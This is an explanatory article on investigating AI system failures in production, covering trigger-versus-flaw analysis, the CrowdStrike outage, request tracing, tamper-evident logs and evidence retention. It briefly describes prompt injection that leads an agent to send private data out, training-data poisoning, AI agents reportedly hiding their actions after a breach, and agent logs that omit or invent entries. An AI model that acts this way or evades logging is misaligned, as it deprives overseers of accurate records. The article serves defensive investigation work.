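# Investigating AI failures in production: tracing the cause and explaining why testing missed it

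## What does an investigation of an AI failure try to find out?

When an AI system passes its tests but fails in *production*, the engineers' term for real use, an investigation tries to find out what set off the failure and why testing before release did not reveal it. The failure may be an assistant that sends private data to a stranger, or a chatbot whose answers get worse for some customers but not others. Security engineers and data scientists investigate using logs, stored inputs and experiments.

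*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) uses the term "single-incident causal analysis" for reconstructing what happened in one event and why, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as still in its early stages. Two of the largest AI companies have nevertheless published investigations of their own failures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) examines an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of its model Claude. Most of the methods come from older fields, especially computer security and the engineering of reliable software.

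### The parts of a deployed system

A model on its own is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It takes in text and produces text. Most of what makes it a product is built around it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with the usual parts, in which a financial advice firm uses another company's model to run an assistant for its clients. The firm writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions placed before every conversation. It keeps a *retrieval store*, a searchable collection of documents from which the software picks passages relevant to the client's question. It also gives the assistant a *tool*, a program the model can use to act outside the conversation. In this case, the tool carries out transactions, subject to a set of policy checks.

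The *harness* (often called "scaffolding") is the software that connects these parts. When a client types a question, the harness joins the system prompt, the earlier turns, the new message and the retrieved passages into one long text, the *assembled context*. It sends that text to the serving machines, the computers that run the model. If the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model may run many times before the client sees an answer, and the client never sees most of the text used to produce it.

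In the invented case, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and later sets off a transaction that nobody authorised. The fault could be in any part of the system. Someone may have added bad examples to the data for the model's last round of training, or corrupted an entry in the retrieval store. An attacker may have planted text in material the model reads, which the model then treats as an instruction (*prompt injection*). The model's maker may have changed the model. Or the checks on the transaction tool may be weak. A client would see the same bad advice and unauthorised transaction in all five cases.

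Faults in the harness are especially easy to blame on the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that fails to fix a bug because its harness does not pass on all the error messages. Someone who read only the agent's answer would conclude that the model is bad at programming.

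### How companies test before release

A *pre-deployment test*, or evaluation, gives the system an input and scores the output by some rule. The scorer can be a short program, a second model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always tests the model and the harness together, so the test harness should work much like the production one.

OpenAI described the checks it ran on new models in the spring of 2025. Offline evaluations tested the model, without real users, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experts inside the company also spent time talking to each new model, which staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress. The last check was a small *A/B test*, which gives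 two versions to two random groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Many software companies add a staged release. The new version goes first to the company's own staff or to a few customers, and engineers watch for problems before releasing it to everyone.

None of these methods is complete, and Anthropic describes the weaknesses of each. Automated tests are quick and repeatable, but they create false confidence when they do not resemble real use. A/B tests measure what happens to actual users, but they take days or weeks and reveal little about why a metric changed. Anthropic's answer is to combine methods, following the "Swiss cheese model" of safety engineering, in which every layer of defence has holes but a failure that gets through one layer can be caught by another. This assumes that the holes are in different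 places. If several tests share a blind spot, adding another test with the same blind spot will not catch the failures they miss.

### Trigger, flaw and missed test

An investigation looks for three things that are easy to confuse. The *trigger* is the particular input or event that set off the failure. The *flaw* is the lasting weakness that let the trigger do harm. The *testing gap* is the shortcoming in testing that let the flaw reach production. Each needs its own fix, and a team that finds only the trigger will probably stop the current failure but leave the flaw in place to cause another.

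Google's *Example Postmortem*, a model for the reviews its engineers write after an outage, uses an invented story to show the difference between a trigger and a flaw. After news breaks of a newly discovered Shakespeare sonnet, traffic to a search engine for his works rises 88-fold, and the service goes down for 66 minutes. People are searching for a word that appears in the sonnet but nowhere else in Shakespeare. Each search for a word that isn't in the index leaks a little of a resource the servers need, and the leak was too small for anyone to notice under normal traffic. The surge in traffic is the trigger and the leak is the flaw. The engineers end the outage by adding capacity and indexing the sonnet, but a programmer has to fix the leak separately.

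Google's form has entries for root causes, the trigger and how the team detected the problem, but none for why testing missed the leak. That question comes up only indirectly, in a to-do list that assigns one engineer to write *regression tests*, which a team keeps to check that a repaired fault has not returned.

Because the form separates triggers from causes, Google can count them separately. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New program releases triggered 37% of outages and new configuration settings 31%, so about two thirds began with a deliberate change. The most common root causes were software faults (41%), failures in the development process (20%) and complex system behaviour (17%). These causes are conditions rather than events, and they may have existed for years, so asking what changed just before an outage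 is a good way to find the trigger but can miss the underlying flaw.

The same distinction applies to AI. When a web page with hidden instructions makes an agent send a user's private data to a third party, the page is the trigger. According to Ezell and colleagues, the flaw can be that the system does too little to clean the text it takes in. Blocking that page would leave the agent vulnerable to other pages like it. The trigger can also come from the company that runs the system. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI, someone had modified the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. To find the flaw behind that trigger, an investigator would have to examine how such an edit could reach production.

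### From one root cause to a chain of causes

The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that accidents in complex systems have no single root cause. Systems that can do great harm have many layers of defence, so one fault is rarely enough to cause a disaster. An accident needs several small faults at once. Each is necessary and only the combination is sufficient, so no single fault can be called *the* cause. In Cook's view, the search for a root cause reflects a social need to blame someone or something. It also leads to poor remedies, because engineers who block the last step before the accident guard against a combination of faults that was unlikely to recur anyway.

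This account of why accidents happen is persuasive, but it gives less help to an engineer who has to decide what to fix. If every fault was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented this accident, and the engineer still has to judge which removal would prevent the most other accidents. Google also couldn't have calculated its percentages unless someone had assigned outages to categories. The practical compromise has been to keep looking for causes and to expect several.

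Ezell and colleagues describe a "chain of causes" behind AI agent failures, an idea they take from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. Accident investigators there use a scheme with four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions around it, the supervision, and the organisation's practices. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues propose three groups of causes. System factors are choices made in building the product, such as training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear request, an unavailable tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, and they are closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap in places, and they want analysts to choose the label that best points to a remedy.

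An investigation should also look for causes within the organisation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for how insurers should handle AI agents, treats aviation as the standard because crash investigators almost always look beyond the technical fault to maintenance schedules, training and failures of communication. Regulators have begun to ask for similar work. Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025 that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one or what information to base it on.

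### What investigators borrow from digital forensics

Digital forensics is the discipline of finding out from computer data what happened, in a way that other people can check. A standard guide comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as its Special Publication 800-86. In it Kent, Chevalier and colleagues (2006), in *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, divide the work into four phases:

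- **Collection:** investigators identify the possible sources of data, label and copy them, and protect the copies from change.
- **Examination:** they extract what matters. A day's firewall log may hold millions of records, of which five concern the event.
- **Analysis:** they connect the pieces. One log may tie an event to a machine, a second ties it to a user account, and a third gives that user's actions.
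- **Reporting:** they present the findings, describe their methods and recommend improvements.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a slightly different set of phases for AI: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. Kent and colleagues treat preservation as part of collection, but it is a separate phase in the AI version because so much of the evidence changes or disappears. The firm in the invented case, for example, keeps adding documents to its retrieval store, and the context behind a bad answer may be gone as soon as the request ends unless someone has arranged to keep it.

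Preserving evidence includes keeping a *chain of custody*, a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, what they did with it and when. Investigators store the original securely and work on a copy. They also compute a message digest, a short string that changes if the data changes, for both the original and the copy. If the digests match, the copy is faithful. These steps let investigators answer anyone who suspects that the log was altered, but they don't explain the failure.

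The main difference between forensics and debugging is that a forensic finding must convince a sceptic. A programmer who is debugging wants the fault to go away, and may keep changing and restarting the system until it does. Dehghantanha and Homayoun require a forensic finding to withstand outside challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. Investigators must often work without access to the whole system. Restoring the old version of a product is usually best for its users, but it may erase the state that investigators need to study.

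In their forensics guide, Kent and colleagues tell analysts to draw a conclusion from the available data or determine that none is possible yet. When two explanations remain plausible, analysts should try to prove or disprove each, and the final report should give due consideration to both. The guide applies to operational problems as well as crimes and break-ins, and most AI failures are operational problems.

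Here, "AI forensics" means investigating AI systems themselves. In much of the literature, the term means using AI to help with ordinary forensic work, such as sorting through seized files.

### A conventional case: the CrowdStrike crash of 2024

A failure of ordinary software shows what a full set of answers looks like. CrowdStrike's security program, the Falcon sensor, watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small update that put more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Fortune (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, took television broadcasts off air and disrupted banks and hospitals.

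The update, Channel File 291, contained data rather than program code. It held patterns for the sensor to look for in the messages that programs on a computer send one another. An earlier release of the sensor, version 7.11 of February 2024, had introduced the code that compares these messages with the patterns. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), that release defined a new pattern type with 21 fields, but the code that gathered the values to compare with them supplied only 20.

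This did no harm for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the 21st value. One of the two new patterns of 19 July required a specific match in that field. When the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, it read whatever was in memory past the end of the list, used it as an address and crashed.

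The company demonstrated this with very direct evidence from a crash dump, a copy of part of a machine's memory at the moment of failure. The dump shows a list of 20 valid addresses followed by a 21st value that doesn't point to valid memory. It also shows a processor register holding the position of the 21st item.

So the new pattern was the trigger. The flaw was the wrong count, together with the lack of a check to stop the code from reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike removed the trigger by withdrawing the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It added the missing check on 25 July.

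The explanation of why testing missed the fault is the most instructive part. CrowdStrike ran a fixed set of 12 automated tests on the new pattern type, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March used a pattern designed to match any possible value. Four patterns then went out to customers in March and April and worked, again without checking the 21st field. A separate program, the Content Validator, examined the pattern that caused the crash before its release, but found nothing wrong because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. In terms of the Swiss cheese model, the holes in all the layers lined up. Each success also increased the company's trust in the next release. According to the preliminary review, CrowdStrike sent out the July patterns on the basis of the March stress test, its confidence in the validator and the earlier successful releases.

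Another missing defence was a staged release. CrowdStrike released new sensor code first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it did not do this with data files like this one, which were meant for responding quickly to new threats. A staged release would probably have confined the crash to a small number of machines, though it would not have removed the flaw.

CrowdStrike's account changed during the inquiry. The preliminary review, five days after the crash, attributed the release of the bad pattern to a bug in the validator. The full analysis of 6 August lists six findings and attributes the crash to a "confluence" of problems, which is close to Cook's view even though the title uses the words "root cause". In response to the findings, CrowdStrike now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, tests every field with a specific value, and releases data files in stages.

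The report is CrowdStrike's account of its own failure, though the company also hired two outside firms to review the code. It is strongest on the technical causes and gives little detail about the organisational ones. For example, the sixth finding is that each pattern should be released in stages, but the report does not explain who had decided otherwise or why, which an aviation investigator would have tried to find out.

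### What makes AI failures harder to investigate

CrowdStrike's engineers were looking for a consistent fault, in which the same file made the same code read past the end of the same list. But a language model can answer a question well on one run and badly on the next, so a failure may have been real even if it does not recur when investigators try the input again.

They also had files in which a programmer could find and compare the numbers 20 and 21. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, none of which can be read as an instruction to flatter, so even the company that trained the model may have to settle for a likely explanation. OpenAI could offer only an "early assessment" that several changes in its flattering update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

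A failure may also involve neither an attacker nor a broken part. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the attacks an investigator should consider, and add the possibility that a model working exactly as it should has produced a harmful output. Ezell and colleagues describe a milder case, a customer service agent that looks up a client's order history before giving advice. Sometimes a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. The customer gets worse help even though the limit, and arguably the agent, worked as intended.

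Investigators have to decide what an AI system should have done before they can say that it failed. A computer crash is clearly a failure, but even a formal test can wrongly count an AI system's answer as one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the one the test's designers had in mind.

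## What has to be recorded before a failure for it to be traceable?

CrowdStrike's engineers had a crash dump to work from. A language model that gives a bad answer doesn't crash, and nothing automatically saves its state at that moment, so investigators have only what the company had already arranged to store.

### The record of one request

Suppose a client of the financial advice firm asks its assistant whether she can take money out of a savings account early. The harness retrieves a passage from the fee schedule, and the model uses a tool to look up her account before it answers. The client reads "You can withdraw at any time" on her screen. She withdraws the money, pays a penalty and complains three weeks later.

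A usable record of this invented request could look like this:

```
{
  "trace_id": "req-7f3a",
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:14:03Z",
  "model_version": "advisor-2026-10-02",
  "sampling": {"temperature": 0.7, "seed": 4412},
  "harness_version": "3.8.1",
  "experiments": {"short_answers": "B"},
  "contexts_sent": ["sha256:5e07...", "sha256:91c4..."],
  "retrieved": [{"passage": "fee-schedule/p3",
                 "store_version": "2026-11-11"}],
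  "tool_calls": [{"call": "get_account(1182)",
                  "result": "fixed term, ends 2027-06-01"}],
  "raw_output": "You can withdraw at any time. A 2% fee
                 applies before 1 June 2027.",
  "shown_to_user": "You can withdraw at any time."
}
```

The model ran twice, once to request the account lookup and once to answer, so the record lists two contexts. Each entry is a message digest that points to the full text in a separate store.

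With this record, an investigator can trace the failure in a few minutes. The model did mention the fee, but the harness cut off everything after the first sentence because the client was in group B of an experiment with shorter answers. An investigator who had only the displayed answer would probably have blamed the model. If the firm's test version did not run the experiment, asking it the same question would have produced a correct answer and left the failure unexplained.

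Each missing field would leave a different question open:

| What the firm stores | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Identifier shared by all steps | Which passages, tool results and output belong to the same request? |
| Assembled context as sent | What text did the model receive? |
| Exact model version | Is this the model the firm tested, and is it still running? |
| Sampling settings | How much could the answer vary by chance, and which settings should a repeat run use? |
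| Retrieved passages and version of the store | Was the document wrong, or did the search pick the wrong document? |
| Tool calls and results | Did the tool return bad data, or did the model misuse good data? |
| Harness version and active experiments | Why did this client get a bad answer when others did not? |
| Raw output | Did the model make the mistake, or did later software change its answer? |

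The recorded context has to be the exact text the harness sent. If a firm saves space by keeping only the template (system prompt, then passages, then question) and fills it in again when someone complains, the rebuilt text will come from the current store and the current code. If the original fault was in the assembly, such as a passage cut in half or another client's history in the wrong place, the rebuilt text might well be correct and the fault would not show.

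The record should include the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each next piece of text from the probabilities that the model computes. The temperature sets how often it picks a less likely piece, and the seed is the number that starts the random choices. These settings matter for a *replay*, running a recorded input again under the recorded conditions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a replay may also depend on routing, the choice of which model or machines handle a request, so the record should include routing too.

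Engineers can take names for these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* covers the conversation identifier, the requested model and the seed, and its registry has a field for the whole chat history sent to the model. OpenTelemetry's example of a requested model is "gpt-4". A name like that can refer to several successive versions, so the firm also needs to store the exact version that answered.

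For each tool call, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. It also has separate fields for policy checks, which may have blocked the action, and for human approval. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers and some contracts forbid storing it. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In tests on simulated agent runs, 1.3% of the hits from a plain text search for policy-check decisions were relevant, compared with all of the hits from a query on the named fields.

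A *trace* is a linked record of every step taken to serve one request. An *audit log* is a protected record of who or what did which action, and when. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that it include approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can find out who authorised a change as well as what changed. Neither kind of record can replace the other. According to Microsoft's documentation, audit records for its Copilot assistants include the user, the time, the files opened and the model version, but identify messages only by number. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log contains an identifier for the conversation but not its text. An investigator could use such a log to find out for which user the assistant opened a file, but not why it misread the file.

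### What disappears first

After a failure, the usual rule in computer forensics is to copy first whatever will disappear soonest. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), better known as RFC 3227, gives an "order of volatility" for a typical computer: the processor's registers and cache, then memory, temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the layout of the network and finally archived copies. It also advises against shutting a machine down before the collection is complete, and says that investigators who must choose between collecting and analysing should collect first.

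Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order with nine levels for AI systems:

1. **Memory of the AI chips.** It holds the model's intermediate calculations, and the next request may overwrite them.
2. **The assembled context.** It usually disappears with the request unless the serving software saves it.
3. **Network traffic and tool calls in transit.** Only a capture that is already running can record them.
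4. **Ordinary memory of the serving machines.** Standard forensic tools can copy it but are not yet good at interpreting the parts that belong to AI software.
5. **Serving logs.** They are easy to collect if they exist.
6. **The retrieval store.** It survives, but changes whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes a document.
7. **Saved agent traces and agent memory.** They exist only where the harness records them.
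8. **Model weights.** They are stable, but only whoever holds the model can examine them.
9. **Training data and the history of the training.** These are the most stable and usually stay with the developer.

With an ordinary computer, an investigator who arrives in time can still copy the running machine's memory, but the data in the top three levels of the AI list is mostly gone before anyone complains. The list is therefore at least as useful for deciding what to record in advance as for deciding what to collect afterwards. Acting quickly can still preserve the data in some levels. Before rolling back to an older version, for example, a firm can quickly copy the retrieval store and the configuration, which the rollback would overwrite.

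Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that lasts longest, the weights and the training data, is often also what best explains a failure, but the party first harmed usually has no access to it. In their invented case, the advice firm could show that the suspect entry in its retrieval store did not reproduce the bad advice by itself, and that the policy checks had run as configured. Only the model's maker could trace the advice to poisoned examples in the training data.

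This holds best for faults inside the model. If the cause is a planted instruction or a harness that cuts off answers, the assembled context and the raw output are better evidence than the weights, and the firm has both if it stored them. Even then, it may not know which model produced the output. The maker can update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation, and an outsider usually has no way to check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it.

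### How a log reveals tampering

A log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it after the failure. The usual safeguard is a *hash chain*, in which each record carries a message digest, or hash, of the one before. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of record number *n* is

h(n) = SHA-256( h(n−1), n, content of record n )

where SHA-256 is a standard function for computing digests. Suppose someone changes record 500. Its hash no longer matches its content. If the intruder corrects that hash, record 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting a record from the middle leaves a gap in the numbering.

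The idea is much older than language models. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, which Schneier and Kelsey adapted to protect logs on machines that an attacker might take over.

An intruder who controls the whole log can still recompute every hash from record 500 onwards to make a consistent chain. The intruder can also delete the most recent records without breaking the chain. The firm can detect either change only by comparing the log with a copy of a later hash that the intruder cannot reach. It therefore sends hashes at regular intervals to a store that the AI system can add to but not rewrite. Sending complete records is better, because a hash alone can prove that someone changed the log but cannot restore the original.

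The intruder may be the AI system itself. The Standard reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated a breach of the AI company Hugging Face and found that AI agents had tried to hide what they had done.

How independent of the operator the copy must be depends on who has to trust it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for a company's internal audits. In a dispute between companies, the other side may not trust storage that the operator runs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that when the operator keeps an append-only log, others still have to trust the operator. When the parties can't agree on a keeper they both trust, Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the hashes on a public blockchain. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and added about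 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

A valid chain proves that nobody has changed the records since the outside copy was made, but it does not prove that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their aims. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass, keeps its own list, which shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Without the gateway's list, nobody would have known that the agent's log and the outgoing mail differed.

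*Hearsay* (2026) describes an experiment on the same weakness. A ledger kept outside the harness stores every request to the model and every reply, and a program compares it with the harness's own log. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and an entry found only in the log was invented or rewritten. Zhao reports that when the researchers deliberately introduced 28 omissions and fabrications, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while the outside ledger flagged all 28. One would expect this, because a hash chain protects whatever the harness writes, including false entries.

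Even a complete log can contain untrue statements. *Hearsay* notes that most of what examiners cite from the ledger is the agent's own words, and such an entry proves only that the agent produced those words. If an agent reports that it ran the tests, investigators should look for the record written by the program that runs them.

### The gap in Microsoft's Copilot log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search and summarise a company's documents, had this problem in 2025. According to Microsoft's documentation, an audit log records the files Copilot opens. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reports that on 4 July 2025 he noticed Copilot sometimes summarised a file without any entry for it in the log. He could reproduce the gap whenever he wanted by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. He had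 found it by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, and concluded that it could also appear by chance at any company that used Copilot.

Korman reported it to Microsoft, which released the full fix on 17 August. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024. If so, some customers' logs may have been incomplete for a year.

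Microsoft told Korman that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, because customers did not have to install anything. This contradicted the policy its Security Response Center had announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which was to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. Microsoft then gave a second reason, that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

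Korman has the better argument. Microsoft's fix could correct only future logs. A hospital that has to know who opened a patient's file, for example, would need to be told that a missing entry from before August 2025 does not prove that no one opened it.

The trick with the link suggests that Copilot's log entry depended on the reference in the answer, not on opening the file, although Microsoft gave Korman no technical explanation. Korman notes that the log is designed to record a file opened by Copilot as a Copilot interaction rather than as ordinary file access by the user, so there was probably no second record to expose the gap.

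A company can look for such gaps by carrying out known actions and checking that each one appears in the log. It needs to repeat the check, because logging that works can later fail. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports such a test. In August 2025 the researchers changed the settings of an agent they had built, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of recorded events. Four types of event were missing, including the removal of an agent's login requirement and changes to the setting that controls the logging of conversations. Someone could therefore have switched that logging off without leaving a trace. Microsoft fixed all four by October. Two of them later became unreliable again, and in March 2026 Microsoft said that it could not reproduce the problem.

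### Privacy, cost and retention

The assembled context is the most useful thing to store and also the most sensitive. The advice firm's contexts contain its clients' questions, balances and family circumstances. Because contexts can be this sensitive, an earlier version of the standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any software that records prompts and answers to offer a way to turn the recording off. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that OpenTelemetry's tool for OpenAI's models records prompts and answers only if a developer turns the recording on. A firm that keeps the tool's default settings will have the time and model name for every request but no text.

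Text also takes up space. If each request contains 120 kilobytes of text, a million requests a day come to 120 gigabytes. An agent may call the model a hundred times to handle one request and resend most of the context each time, which would raise the daily total to 12 terabytes. Storing each repeated passage only once saves most of that space, provided the firm can still rebuild the exact text.

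The lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI showed how hard it is to keep evidence while protecting privacy. The publishers wanted OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the court wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On 13 May, Wang (2025) noted in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI had still not said whether it would take such steps without an order, and directed it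 to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that a user or a privacy law required it to delete.

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the newspaper's demand an overreach. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, and removes the inputs and outputs of business customers' programs from its logs after 30 days. A court's preservation order suspended these removals for most users. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still has to keep most of what it had set aside by then, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

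The case shows that a company may be unable to keep a promise to delete data once the data exist. It was about copyright, and it doesn't settle how long a company should keep logs to investigate failures. The order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their inputs and outputs. This gives strong protection, but if one of these customers has a failure, OpenAI has no text to examine and the customer has to rely on its own records.

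A 30-day limit also risks deleting evidence before anyone knows it is needed. The client who complained after three weeks left the firm nine days to save the evidence. If she had noticed the penalty only on a quarterly statement, the context would have been gone. Yet keeping everything for years would expose every client to a leak or a court order to help a few investigations. Even when text is stored, the people who need it sometimes can't read it. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited what its engineers could read.

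Some designs reduce the conflict. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. This works while the operator cooperates, but a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content when the retention period ends but keeps the hashes and the decisions, so the chain still passes its checks. An investigator can then prove that an action took place and whether the system allowed it, but can no longer replay the request. A sensible compromise for the advice firm might be to keep full contexts for a few months under tight access rules, and small fields such as versions and experiments for much longer.

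### What sampling loses

Another way to save space and protect privacy is to store only a random sample of requests. This works well for measuring something common, such as the average length of an answer, and badly for tracing a rare failure. If a firm stores each request with probability *p* and a fault touches *n* requests, the chance of holding at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a firm stores 1% of its requests at random and a fault affects 50, the chance that it has stored at least one affected request is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. It would need at least two to look for a common factor, and the chance of that is only about 9%. To be 95% sure of having at least one, it would have to store nearly 6% of its requests or wait until the fault had affected about 300.

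The calculation assumes that the firm decides once per request whether to store it, and then stores either all of it or none. If the retrieval store, the tool server and the model server each sampled 1% of requests independently, all three would keep their part of only one request in a million. The first program to handle a request should therefore decide whether to store it and pass that decision on with the identifier.

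A firm can do better by storing everything for a short time and choosing later what to keep. It might keep all requests for two weeks, then delete most of them but retain those that led to an error or a complaint, plus a random 1%. This plan would probably have deleted the request from the client with the savings account, because she complained a week too late and nothing about her request looked like an error. The random 1% is still worth keeping because complaints alone don't show what ordinary requests look like.

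## How are the failed requests found among millions?

A complaint is usually about one bad answer. To find the cause and know whom to warn, investigators need the other requests that failed in the same way. They also need some that succeeded, for comparison.

### From one complaint to a group of requests

In the invented case of the savings account, the client complains three weeks after the bad answer. She remembers the morning and roughly what she read. The firm lists the requests from her account on that day and searches them for the words she remembers. It searches both the displayed text and the raw output, since the two can differ. It also has to convert the time, because the records use universal time and an answer she read at 10:14 in Berlin is logged at 09:14.

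The matching record contains the request's identifier. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk about keeping Claude running at Anthropic, Alex Palcuie said that his systems log differently in different clouds and share only this identifier. He has Claude follow a failed request through all of them. The resulting timeline might show that the request passed between three servers and came back after a ten-second limit had expired.

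Next, investigators determine the time window. The first complaint is a poor guide to when the trouble began, because people complain late or not at all. A better method is to pick a sign of the known failure and search back through earlier requests until it no longer appears. For the advice firm, that sign is a displayed answer shorter than the model's raw output. If the earliest such request dates from 3 November and the latest from this morning, the fault is still active.

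They then compare failed requests with successful ones from the same period by model and harness version, region, chip type, language, context length and active experiments. A company-wide average can hide a fault that affects only a small group of requests, such as those that Anthropic's servers misrouted in 2025. The comparison has to use failure rates, because raw counts mostly reflect how much traffic each group gets. If 60% of the bad answers and 60% of the traffic come from Europe, the region is probably irrelevant.

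Rates can mislead too when two features overlap. Suppose the firm tried its shorter answers (group B) mainly on its phone app:

| Failed requests | Phone app | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 of 12,000 | 0 of 18,000 |
| Group B | 160 of 8,000 (2%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| Both groups | 160 of 20,000 (0.8%) | 40 of 20,000 (0.2%) |

Within group B, the phone app and the website fail equally often. Overall, the phone app appears to fail four times as often as the website, but only because more of its requests were in the experiment.

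Comparing many features also produces false leads. Suppose 20 independent features have nothing to do with a failure, and each has a 5% chance of looking related to it by accident. The chance that at least one will look related is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Investigators can check a lead by looking for the same difference in requests from another day.

### What changed just before the failure

Once investigators know when the failures started, they draw up a timeline of releases, new settings, experiments and edits to the retrieval store. Such changes are a sensible place to look, since most of Google's outages began with a deliberate change. Palcuie's company keeps a hand-picked list of major changes, and he gives Claude the time of an incident and asks what changed around then.

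Looking for a recent change can mislead, because there nearly always is one. If a company makes 40 changes a day at random times, there is an 81% chance that it made at least one in the hour before a failure that no change caused. The flaw may also be much older than the change that triggered it, as it was at CrowdStrike.

Palcuie treats the changes as possible causes to check. When Claude says it has found the root cause, he replies that it has found three possible issues. If a release is easy to undo, he undoes it and checks whether the errors fall. Timing is also better evidence when the same match recurs. If a release reached Europe on Monday and Asia on Thursday, and failures began in each region on the day it arrived, coincidence is much less likely.

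### Where a language model helps with logs

On New Year's Eve 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was returning a growing number of internal errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate and gave it notes on how a request travels through the system and where to find the data. Within seconds, Claude traced the errors to the code that processes images, which nobody had changed recently. It read some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 new accounts with the same pattern of email address, most of which had never sent a request.

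Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. He said he would otherwise have marked it as an ordinary bug and not alerted the account abuse team. A list of recent releases would not have helped him, because the change was in what users were sending.

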